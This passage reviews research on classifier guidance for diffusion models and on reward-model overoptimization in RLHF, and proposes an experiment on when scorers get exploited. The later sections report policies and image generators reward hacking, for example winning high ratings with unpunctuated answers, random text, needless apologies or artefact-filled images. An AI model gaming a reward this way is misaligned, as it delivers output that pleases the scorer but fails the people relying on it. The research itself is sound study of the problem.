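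They also guided two newer diffusion models. On ImageNet at 64×64, guidance lowered EDM's FID from 2.35 to 2.22 with 36 sampling steps, and from 3.64 to 3.38 with 10 steps. They used $\tau_2=0$, so the guidance was the gradient of the target's logit alone, and they chose the guidance scale separately for different numbers of steps. The ResNet received the noisy image itself here, rescaled to a fixed length. Based on Vaeth and colleagues' results, we would expect such an input to give nearly random directions, so even these modest gains are surprising.

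The test with DiT combines the ResNet with classifier-free guidance. The sampler decodes DiT's predicted clean latent to pixels for the ResNet and backpropagates the gradient through the decoder. It then rescales this gradient to the length of the classifier-free term and adds a fraction of it. At 256×256, FID improved from 2.27 to 2.12. Recall rose from 0.57 to 0.59, while precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, fell from 0.828 to 0.817. The added classifier therefore made the images slightly more varied and less realistic, whereas guidance usually does the opposite.

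The evidence for CLIP is limited to sample images and CLIP scores. Ma and colleagues guided Dhariwal and Nichol's 256×256 model with the public CLIP applied to $\hat x_0$, using prompts such as "Van Gogh Style Cat". They report sampling about five times as fast as Universal Guidance, and the sine schedule gave higher CLIP scores throughout. Because CLIP was also the guide, the scores mainly show that stronger guidance raises the guiding objective. The test didn't include a noised CLIP, so it doesn't show whether the GLIDE team needed to train one.

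### Adversarial training on top of noise

Kawar and colleagues kept the noise-trained classifier and tried to improve its gradients. They trained Dhariwal and Nichol's architecture from scratch. After adding noise to a training image, they altered it further in up to seven small steps chosen to make the classifier fail, stopping as soon as it did. They then trained the classifier on the altered image with its true label. Stopping early matters at high noise, where taking all seven steps could overwhelm a classifier that has not yet learned anything.

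The alterations have a total length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the image's 49,152 values, that is about 0.002 per value, or less than a third of a brightness step. Gaussian noise with a weight of only 0.1 has a length of about 22. Training on random noise therefore doesn't protect a classifier against much smaller changes chosen to fool it.

On ImageNet at 128×128, FID improved from 2.97 to 2.85 with 50,000 images. Each classifier used its own best guidance scale, 0.5 for the ordinary noise-trained one and 1 for the adversarially trained one. Kawar and colleagues see the value of 1 as agreeing with theory, but scale 1 is the correct value only for a diffusion model that doesn't know the class, and theirs does. Their sweep of the scale is more informative:

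| Guidance scale | Precision and recall, noise-trained | Precision and recall, also adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.53 | 0.82, 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.46 | 0.86, 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86, 0.37 | 0.89, 0.39 |

At a guidance scale of 0.5, the two classifiers are practically equal. With stronger guidance, the adversarially trained one is better on both measures. We should expect this if its advantage is robustness to a sampler that strongly optimizes against it.

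The human survey covered 200 image pairs. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest saw no difference. By majority vote, the adversarially trained classifier won 61.5% of the pairs and lost 31.5%. The preference is statistically clear, but the split was only about 55 to 45 among answers that favoured one classifier. The survey also used the two different scales. Raters who see one pair at a time can't notice the loss of variety from stronger guidance, so some of the preference may be due to the scale.

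On CIFAR-10, where Kawar and colleagues tested their settings, the adversarially trained classifier had the lower FID at every guidance scale. Its best FID was 7.58, compared with 7.62 for the other classifier and 7.67 without guidance. With 10,000 images, differences this small are weak evidence.

### Giving the classifier the denoised image too

In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) combined the two approaches by giving the classifier both $x_t$ and $\hat x_0$. Their classifier is the same as the noise-trained one except for an extra input layer for the denoised image. For ImageNet they fine-tuned Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, and for CIFAR-10 they trained both versions themselves.

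Giving the classifier the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ as well as the noisy image $x_t$ made the task easier to learn. This helped even though $\hat x_0$ in principle adds no information, since the denoiser computes it from $x_t$. Averaged over all noise levels, accuracy rose from 33.78% to 36.11% on ImageNet and from 54.79% to 57.16% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to rely mostly on $\hat x_0$. When Sastry and colleagues blanked out $x_t$, its accuracy fell only to 50.1%, but when they blanked out $\hat x_0$, its predictions became random.

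| Dataset | FID, $x_t$ only | FID, $x_t$ and $\hat x_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.81 | 2.34 |
| ImageNet 256×256 | 5.44 | 5.24 |

The gain on ImageNet is small, about the same as the difference Dhariwal and Nichol found between training their 256×256 classifier for 150,000 and 500,000 iterations, so the additional training may explain some of it. Precision and recall did not change. The gain on CIFAR-10 is larger, at 17%, and there the diffusion model takes no label, so the classifier has to supply all the class information. Sastry and colleagues also show gradients that look more like the object in the image, but their main results include no human ratings. The method needs more computation at sampling time than an ordinary noise-trained classifier because the gradient has to pass through the denoiser.

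### Certain too early

According to Javid and colleagues, the off-the-shelf classifier's remaining weakness is that its confidence gets close to 100% too early. They tracked a classifier's confidence in $\hat x_0$ during sampling. For the quarter of samples with the highest confidence, it stayed near 100% for most of the run, while the average rose more gradually. Once confidence is that high, the classifier's gradient vanishes, and the rest of the run has almost no guidance.

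The one-dimensional example showed the same failure at $x_t=+0.5$, where guidance through $\hat x_0$ almost vanished although the class was still nearly undecided. Sastry and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary image classifiers, which did not give all classes equal probability even when $\hat x_0$ came from an image at the last noising step, where no information about the class remains.

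This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues' finding that the ResNet is the better calibrated classifier at high noise. But the ResNet's average ECE of about 0.3 means its confidence and accuracy differed by about 30 percentage points, so it was still badly calibrated, though less so than the noise-trained classifier. A vanishing gradient is also correct in some cases, such as near the end of sampling, when the image already clearly shows the target class and the classifier has little to add.

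Javid and colleagues' main remedy subtracts a penalty from the ResNet's score when its class probabilities differ from a fixed distribution, which spreads 90% of the probability evenly over all classes and gives the other 10% to the target class. In the version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty's gradient raises the target's logit when the classifier gives that class less than about 10%, and lowers it above that. So for most of a successful run, it limits the classifier's certainty. With 10,000 images, the penalty lowered FID from 5.34 to 5.12.

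They also fine-tuned a noise-trained classifier with a loss meant to improve calibration, and FID fell from 6.15 to 5.94. For each image the added loss is $\sqrt{(\hat p-a)^2+\beta}$, where $\hat p$ is the classifier's confidence, $a$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is a small constant unrelated to the one in Softplus. ECE compares average confidence with accuracy within each bin, whereas this loss compares confidence with correctness for each image. When $\beta$ is very small, the loss encourages overconfidence, because it is lowest when the classifier is 100% confident in every prediction that is more likely right than wrong. The 3% improvement in FID may therefore have little to do with calibration.

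### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

Four of the studies report FID with 50,000 images on ImageNet at 128×128. The table also includes a value that Javid and colleagues cite from Zheng and colleagues (2022), who trained a noise-aware classifier with a term that discourages certainty.

| Guidance | Trained on noise | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.91 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier | yes | 2.97 |
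| The same architecture with adversarial training | yes | 2.85 |
| Classifier trained to be less certain | yes | 2.68 |
| Classifier-free guidance | yes (the denoiser) | 2.43 |
| ResNet-50 with three changes | no | 2.36 |
| ResNet-101 with three changes | no | 2.19 |
| ResNet-101 with a penalty on certainty as well | no | 2.13 |

The off-the-shelf classifiers outperform every noise-trained one here and save some 200 GPU hours of training. But the ResNets had learned exactly the 1,000 classes the experiment asked for, from the same kind of photographs as the diffusion model. The results are weaker evidence about scorers for captions or attractiveness, where clean-trained scorers are the most useful because labelled data is scarce. All the guiding classifiers in the table also share their training labels with the Inception network behind FID, so Ho and Salimans' worry about fooling Inception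 applies to both kinds. Only Kawar and colleagues checked their result with human raters, and they compared two noise-trained classifiers.

The main disagreement is with GradCheck, where a noise-unaware classifier failed completely on $x_t$. In Ma and colleagues' test, the ResNet on $x_t$ scored only slightly worse than the noise-trained classifier. The two results may not conflict, because the diffusion models differed. GradCheck used an unconditional model, so a useless gradient left the class to chance. Ma and colleagues used a class-conditional model, so useless guidance would have left its ordinary samples more or less unchanged. The estimate of 8.7 for unguided sampling is close to the 8.61 with the ResNet on $x_t$, which fits this explanation. The tests by Kawar and colleagues and by Javid and colleagues also used a class-conditional model, so they measure how well a classifier sharpens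 samples of the right class. This may also be why Sastry and colleagues found a smaller gain on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

The effect of resolution is hard to assess, because Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier only at 128×128. At 64×64 and 256×256, they compared the ResNet only with a diffusion model that has no added classifier. Vaeth and colleagues used 64×64 celebrity faces with only two classes, so the agreement between the two studies covers only small images with easy or familiar labels.

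The off-the-shelf classifier also received much more tuning than the noise-trained one. Ma and colleagues tried several values each for $\beta$, $\tau_2$ and the sine term, and chose among them by FID, the same measure on which they reported success. They describe no such search for the noise-trained classifier, although the same weighting and schedule would work with it without retraining. The closest thing to a comparison without special tuning is the plain ResNet's 7.17 against the noise-trained classifier's 6.15 in Javid and colleagues' test, where the noise-trained classifier is ahead. The comparison comes from two different teams, so the one-point difference is uncertain.

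## Is a scorer exploited sooner when it was not trained on what the optimizer produces?

FID at a well-chosen guidance scale measures how well a scorer can guide sampling, but not how strongly it can be optimized before the sampler exploits it. Measuring that requires raising the guidance strength step by step and recording both the guiding scorer's rating and that of an independent judge, ideally a person. Both ratings usually rise at first. If the scorer is exploitable, the judge's rating then peaks and falls while the scorer's keeps rising. With the same diffusion model and judge, a sampler exploits scorer A sooner than scorer B if the judge's rating starts to fall at a lower guidance strength for A.

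### Measuring how hard a sampler pushes

We can't use the guidance scale $s$ to compare guidance strength across scorers, because the same $s$ multiplies gradients of very different lengths. In the one-dimensional example at a signal level of 0.01, the clean-data classifier's gradient was nearly 1,900 times as long as the correct one.

A better measure is how far guidance has moved the samples from what the model generates without it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots curves of this kind for language models, measuring the distance by the KL divergence between the optimized and the original model. This divergence is the average, over the optimized model's samples, of the logarithm of the ratio of each sample's probability under the optimized model to its probability under the original. If each of these samples is $e$ times as probable as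 before, the divergence is 1 nat.

For a diffusion sampler that adds fresh noise, the divergence is easy to compute. A guided step draws from the same Gaussian as the unguided step, moved sideways by $s\,\Sigma_t g_t$, where $g_t$ is the scorer's gradient and $\Sigma_t$ the step's variance. Adding up the contributions of all steps gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \frac{s^2}{2}\; g_t^{\top}\,\Sigma_t\, g_t\Big]$$

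with the average taken over guided runs. The sum compares whole runs, so it is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images. At step 674 in the one-dimensional example, with $s=1$ and $x_t=-0.5$, the correct gradient contributes about 0.00008 nats and the clean-data classifier's gradient contributes 270.

Even a perfect scorer must move the samples some distance. Suppose an unlabelled model generates ImageNet's 1,000 classes equally often and every image clearly belongs to one class. Steering it perfectly to a single class moves the samples $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ nats. Pushing further can only sharpen the samples within the class or exploit the scorer. A class-conditional model already generates the right class, so its correct distance is zero.

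Methods such as DOODL change the starting noise instead, and limit how far it may move. *MIRA* (2025) proves that keeping the noise close does not guarantee that the resulting image distributions stay close, and gives examples where tiny changes to the noise produce markedly different pictures, so the distance has to be measured on the images.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, since a change unrelated to the reward adds divergence without raising any score. When they optimized a language model in two ways, one method used far more KL than the other to reach the same quality. An uninformative gradient has the same effect in diffusion guidance, so a fair comparison should also plot the judge's rating against the guiding scorer's own gain. The two language-model methods looked much more alike on such a plot. Because scorers can have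 different scales, Gao and colleagues first shifted each scorer so that the unoptimized model's average was zero, then rescaled it on held-out data.

### Noise mismatch and selection mismatch

A sampler can give a scorer unfamiliar inputs in two ways. The first is a noise mismatch, where a scorer trained on clean photographs was not trained on anything like $x_t$. The second is a selection mismatch, which would remain even if every input were a clean, finished picture. A guided sampler tends to generate pictures that the scorer rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake, and an ordinary training collection contains few or none of these misrated pictures.

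Guidance can turn a scorer's rare mistake into the usual result. Suppose a scorer overrates one ordinary image in 10,000, rating it 10 points above all the others. The scorer would look almost perfect on a test set. But if guidance weights the probability of each image by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its rating, each overrated image gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight it would have had with the same rating as the others. The overrated images then make up about 69% of the samples.

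Training a scorer on noised photographs removes the noise mismatch, because the noisy intermediates of an exact, unguided sampler have the same distribution as noised photographs. Guidance introduces a selection mismatch, which grows with guidance strength. Noise training does not reduce this mismatch, because the training images were not selected for high scores.

The two mismatches also differ in whether they change the right answer. The right answer for the same input depends on the noise level, so a classifier can be perfect on clean data and still be wrong on noisy data, as in the one-dimensional example. Selection doesn't change the right answer, because a finished picture of a corgi shows a corgi whether a camera or a guided sampler made it.

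More training data may not fix the selection mismatch. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. When a network can't represent human judgment exactly, training finds the approximation that works best for the examples it was given. Once the optimized model produces different examples, a different approximation would work better. The error remains even with unlimited training data from the original distribution.

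### Why a mismatched scorer need not fail first

These arguments suggest that a scorer should fail sooner when the optimizer produces inputs unlike its training data. In Gao and colleagues' text example, a scorer trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that length itself is good, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Shen and colleagues' smoothness result suggests the same for noise, since averaging over noisy inputs limits how sharply a score can change.

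But a scorer's gradient can be too poor to exploit, because exploitation requires a gradient that raises the score. In GradCheck, guidance by Vaeth and colleagues' clean-trained classifier on $x_t$ didn't raise that classifier's own score, so the score never began to diverge from what it was meant to measure. Making a poor scorer somewhat better, for example by giving it the predicted clean image, may therefore make it easier to exploit. Shen and colleagues' run that reached a low loss without producing an indigo bird may be an example.

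Noise-aware scorers can be exploited too. In GLIDE, guidance with noised CLIP produced higher CLIP scores than classifier-free guidance, but human raters preferred the classifier-free images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* reports that adding adversarial training to noise training slightly improved FID at every guidance scale tested on CIFAR-10.

Ma et al. and Vaeth et al. also got a better FID from modified clean-trained classifiers applied to the predicted clean image than from noise-trained classifiers. But a scorer that gives the best images at a moderate guidance strength can still fail sooner than another as the strength increases.

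### Does classifier guidance attack the classifier?

Ho and Salimans worry that classifier guidance resembles an adversarial attack and may improve FID and Inception score by fooling the Inception network. This concern applies to noise-aware classifiers too. The Inception score is high when the network assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. Ho and Salimans also compare guidance to training generative adversarial networks, whose generators follow a classifier's gradients and were already known to do well on these metrics.

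Their answer was to get the same benefits without a classifier. The table shows their results with classifier-free guidance on ImageNet at 128×128 with 256 sampling steps. The scale is $s$ in the classifier-free formula, so 1 means no guidance.

| Guidance scale | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

The steps here don't follow any classifier's gradient, so good scores are possible without attacking a classifier. Classifier guidance may still get some of its good scores from such an attack.

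In the table, the Inception score keeps rising while FID gets worse from a guidance scale of 1.3 upwards. Exploitation produces the same pattern, but no classifier supplied a gradient here. Ho and Salimans attribute the trade-off to lost variety, because stronger guidance makes the images more typical and less varied. FID gets worse when variety falls, even if each image is excellent. A judge meant to detect exploitation should therefore rate single images, and a separate measure should track variety.

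Dhariwal and Nichol increased the guidance scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. This is only limited evidence that guidance doesn't act as an adversarial attack on the classifier, because they don't locate the point where the classifier's score stops tracking image quality. Guidance resembles an attack in that both follow the classifier's gradient, but the correct update from Bayes' rule does too. If the classifier's probabilities were exact at every noise level, following its gradient would produce exactly the images of the target class. The denoiser also pulls each step back towards plausible images, which an ordinary attack doesn't do.

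Classifier guidance can still be used deliberately to generate adversarial examples, which are images that classifiers mislabel. *NatADiff* (2025) did this at guidance strengths of 20, 50, 100 and 200, with 50 images for each. The attack succeeded more often at higher strengths, and the paper concludes that adversarial guidance works by the same mechanism as ordinary guidance. Ho and Salimans' worry is therefore justified in principle, but whether it applies to a given scorer depends on how wrong the scorer's gradient is at the strength used.

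### What happened to reward models for text

The best evidence on the selection mismatch comes from language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on human choices between pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model (called the policy) produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

Human judges were too expensive for the many measurements that Gao and colleagues wanted, so they put a reward model with 6 billion parameters in the humans' place and called its ratings the gold score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and optimized a policy against each. They did this by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest-rated.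 With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model and method. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold score peaked at a larger $d$. More training data also improved the gold score and reduced exploitation.

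These reward models learned from the starting policy's own answers, so before optimization began, their inputs matched their training data. The same is true of noise-aware scorers before guidance begins. The gold score still rose and then fell as optimization increased, so training on the optimizer's starting distribution did not prevent exploitation.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why a reward model's rating can rise more than true quality. The first is random error in the ratings, because selecting highly rated answers partly selects those whose errors happened to be positive. If the error varies as much as the true quality and both are Gaussian, only half of any gain in the rating is real. This slows progress but can't by itself make the gold score fall. The second reason, which they mainly blame for the fall, is that some answers are so unlike the training data that the link between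 rating and quality weakens. Retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers should help with the second problem.

They also calculated how much it should help. If we split the optimization into $k$ equal parts and train a fresh reward model before each, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

and the peak moves $k$ times as far out in $d$, or $k^2$ times as far in KL. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when $k$ gets large.

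*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four such rounds. In each, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model. They then optimized the policy again, from its original starting point in the most robust version. With the first-round reward model, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. With fourth-round reward models, it stayed positive even at high divergences.

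One version nearly isolates the effect of the training distribution. It trained each new reward model only on the newest answers, so the fourth model had the same architecture, starting weights and number of comparisons as the first. This version still avoided the collapse. The result comes from four random seeds instead of the usual eight. The small amount of data may also exaggerate the effect, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. That threshold may not apply to other models, but a weak first reward model would collapse early for reasons unrelated to its training distribution.

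Adding the newest answers to all the older ones worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size mixture of old and new answers was slightly better than the new answers alone. So ordinary samples remain useful, and a scorer trained only on optimized outputs could become less accurate on ordinary ones. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four. The gains fell well short of the growth that the formula for $k$ rounds predicts.

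Wolf and colleagues describe an ideal reward model that would stay the same if someone optimized against it and retrained it on the results. Such a model would have no selection mismatch. They see no guarantee that repeated rounds of optimization and retraining would produce one, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get the benefit without new answers or labels. They retrained the reward model on the old comparisons but gave more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. On a summarization task, the share of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with two reweighted reward models. Much of this gain comes from a second change: the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model now measures distance from the most recent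 policy instead of the original. In a separate test with one seed, this change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted reward model gave 68.6%, and two gave 71.7%.

The reweighting was also very mild. To keep training stable, they raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair of answers that had become $e^{100}$ times as likely counted only about 1.1 times as much. Powers of up to 0.03 gave no further improvement. Their toy experiment used the full weights and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reweighted models led to a nearly optimal policy, while ordinary training stagnated. This clearly shows that the mechanism can work, but the experiment had only two dimensions.

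*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) updated the reward model during training on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy collapsed from 58% to below 52% around step 120, but with the updated one it didn't. Each update paired a correct answer from the policy with a wrong version of it written by another language model. Because the wrong answers didn't come from the policy's own attempts to gain reward, the comparison doesn't cleanly test the selection mismatch.

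In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find a reward model's mistakes by writing answers that this model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. They tested it under a strict criterion, which counted an attack as successful only if the target model rated the answer above average and a gold model scored it far below average. All of the policy's attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% for a policy simply over-trained against the reward model. The flaws they found included high ratings for answers without punctuation or with random text in the middle.

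Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples and repeated the procedure. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and RLHF could continue for three times as many steps before exploitation appeared. They call the time until exploitation the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. The number of steps doesn't measure KL divergence, though, so a reward model that gives smaller or less consistent rewards could also take longer to exploit because the policy changes more slowly.

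In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer in KL to the original model, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. The paper interprets this as a sign that such reward models are harder to exploit. That may be right, but the judge compared policies that had been optimized to different degrees, so the result doesn't show how much optimization it takes before a reward model's scores stop tracking answer quality, with or without adversarial training.

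| Study | How the reward model's training changed | Where exploitation appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Newest answers in place of the first ones | First model: gold score negative beyond about 200 nats; retrained model: positive throughout |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Old answers, reweighted | No point reported; 73.6% preferred, against 62.9% |
| Hong and colleagues | Updated during training, with altered answers as bad examples | Fixed model: about step 120; updated model: no collapse |
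| Bukharin and colleagues | Added answers found by attack | Three times as many steps |

None of these studies changes only the training distribution. Wolf and colleagues' version with only the newest answers comes closest, and it supports the view that a reward model is exploited later if it was trained on what the optimizer produces.

Training a scorer on new samples isn't enough if their labels can't correct its mistakes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's answers, but the reward model itself sorts them into good and bad, so an answer it overrates would count as a good example. According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), earlier methods that kept updating the policy with fresh comparisons also deteriorated sharply after some number of batches. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to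 rate apologies highly during its original training, so training it on the optimizer's outputs would help only if someone marked the needless apologies as bad.

### How far this carries over to images

Image generators also exploit scorers that rate finished images, where noise can't be the cause. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as rising scores on images that people judge to be worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a wide range of rewards and found that generators consistently reached high scores with unrealistic images full of artefacts.

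A noise-aware critic doesn't prevent exploitation if the underlying rating leaves out something people care about. GenEval, for example, doesn't penalize bare backgrounds. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, the critic receives the step number, but generators trained on GenEval alone still drew the requested objects on missing or simplified backgrounds, sometimes very early in training.

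The experiments with text may understate the danger for guidance, because reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling only use the reward model's ratings, whereas guidance follows its gradient, which can be wrong even where the rating is right. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports a hypothesis from earlier work on a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models that methods with direct access to the reward's gradient are easier to hack. We can't yet quantify the difference.

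### An experiment that would settle it

No diffusion study has varied only the scorer's training images and measured the parting point. A suitable experiment would use one fixed, unlabelled diffusion model and one scorer architecture, trained on four sets of images:

| Training images | What the set addresses |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | Neither mismatch |
| Photographs noised to random steps | Noise mismatch |
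| Half photographs, half guided samples, all noised | Noise and selection mismatch |
| Noised photographs with small alterations chosen to fool the scorer | Noise mismatch and sensitivity to attack |

All four scorers should start from the same weights and learn from the same number of images. The guided samples must replace photographs rather than add to them, because a larger training set alone reduced exploitation in Gao and colleagues' tests. The guided samples should come from a sampler steered by the scorer trained on noised photographs. People would have to label them, since a sample meant to be a goldfinch may not show one. The scorer trained on these samples will make its own mistakes, so the team should guide with it, label the resulting samples and retrain for at least two rounds.

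Each scorer should then guide the model twice, once with $x_t$ as its input and once with the predicted clean image. The noise mismatch is much smaller with the predicted image, so we could see whether noise training still helps in that case. All runs should smooth the gradient in the same way, because Vaeth and colleagues showed that a moving average alone can change the outcome.

For every combination, the researchers would adjust $s$ to reach each of several fixed distances from the unguided model, for example 2, 4, 7, 15, 30 and 60 nats. With 1,000 equally common classes, perfect class guidance would produce a distance of about 7 nats. Human raters would judge whether each image shows the target class and whether it looks more like a photograph than a real photograph of that class shown beside it. Recall would measure variety separately.

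With 1,000 answers per question for each combination of scorer, input and strength, each percentage has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Four scorers, two inputs and six strengths make 48 combinations, so each question needs 48,000 answers. A cheaper plan would first use an independent, adversarially trained classifier to find roughly where each curve turns, then pay human raters only for strengths near those points. Each scorer would also need several training runs, since Wolf and colleagues found that runs collapsed with some random seeds but not others.

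If the scorer trained on noised photographs fails later than the one trained on clean photographs when given $x_t$, but not when given the predicted clean image, noise training matters only when the scorer's inputs are noisy. If the scorer that learned from guided samples fails later than the one trained on noised photographs alone, the selection mismatch is important and can be repaired. If the adversarially altered photographs work equally well, developers could skip labelling guided samples. If all the curves turn at about the same distance, the limit probably comes from the size of the network or the quality of its labels, and changing the training images would do little.
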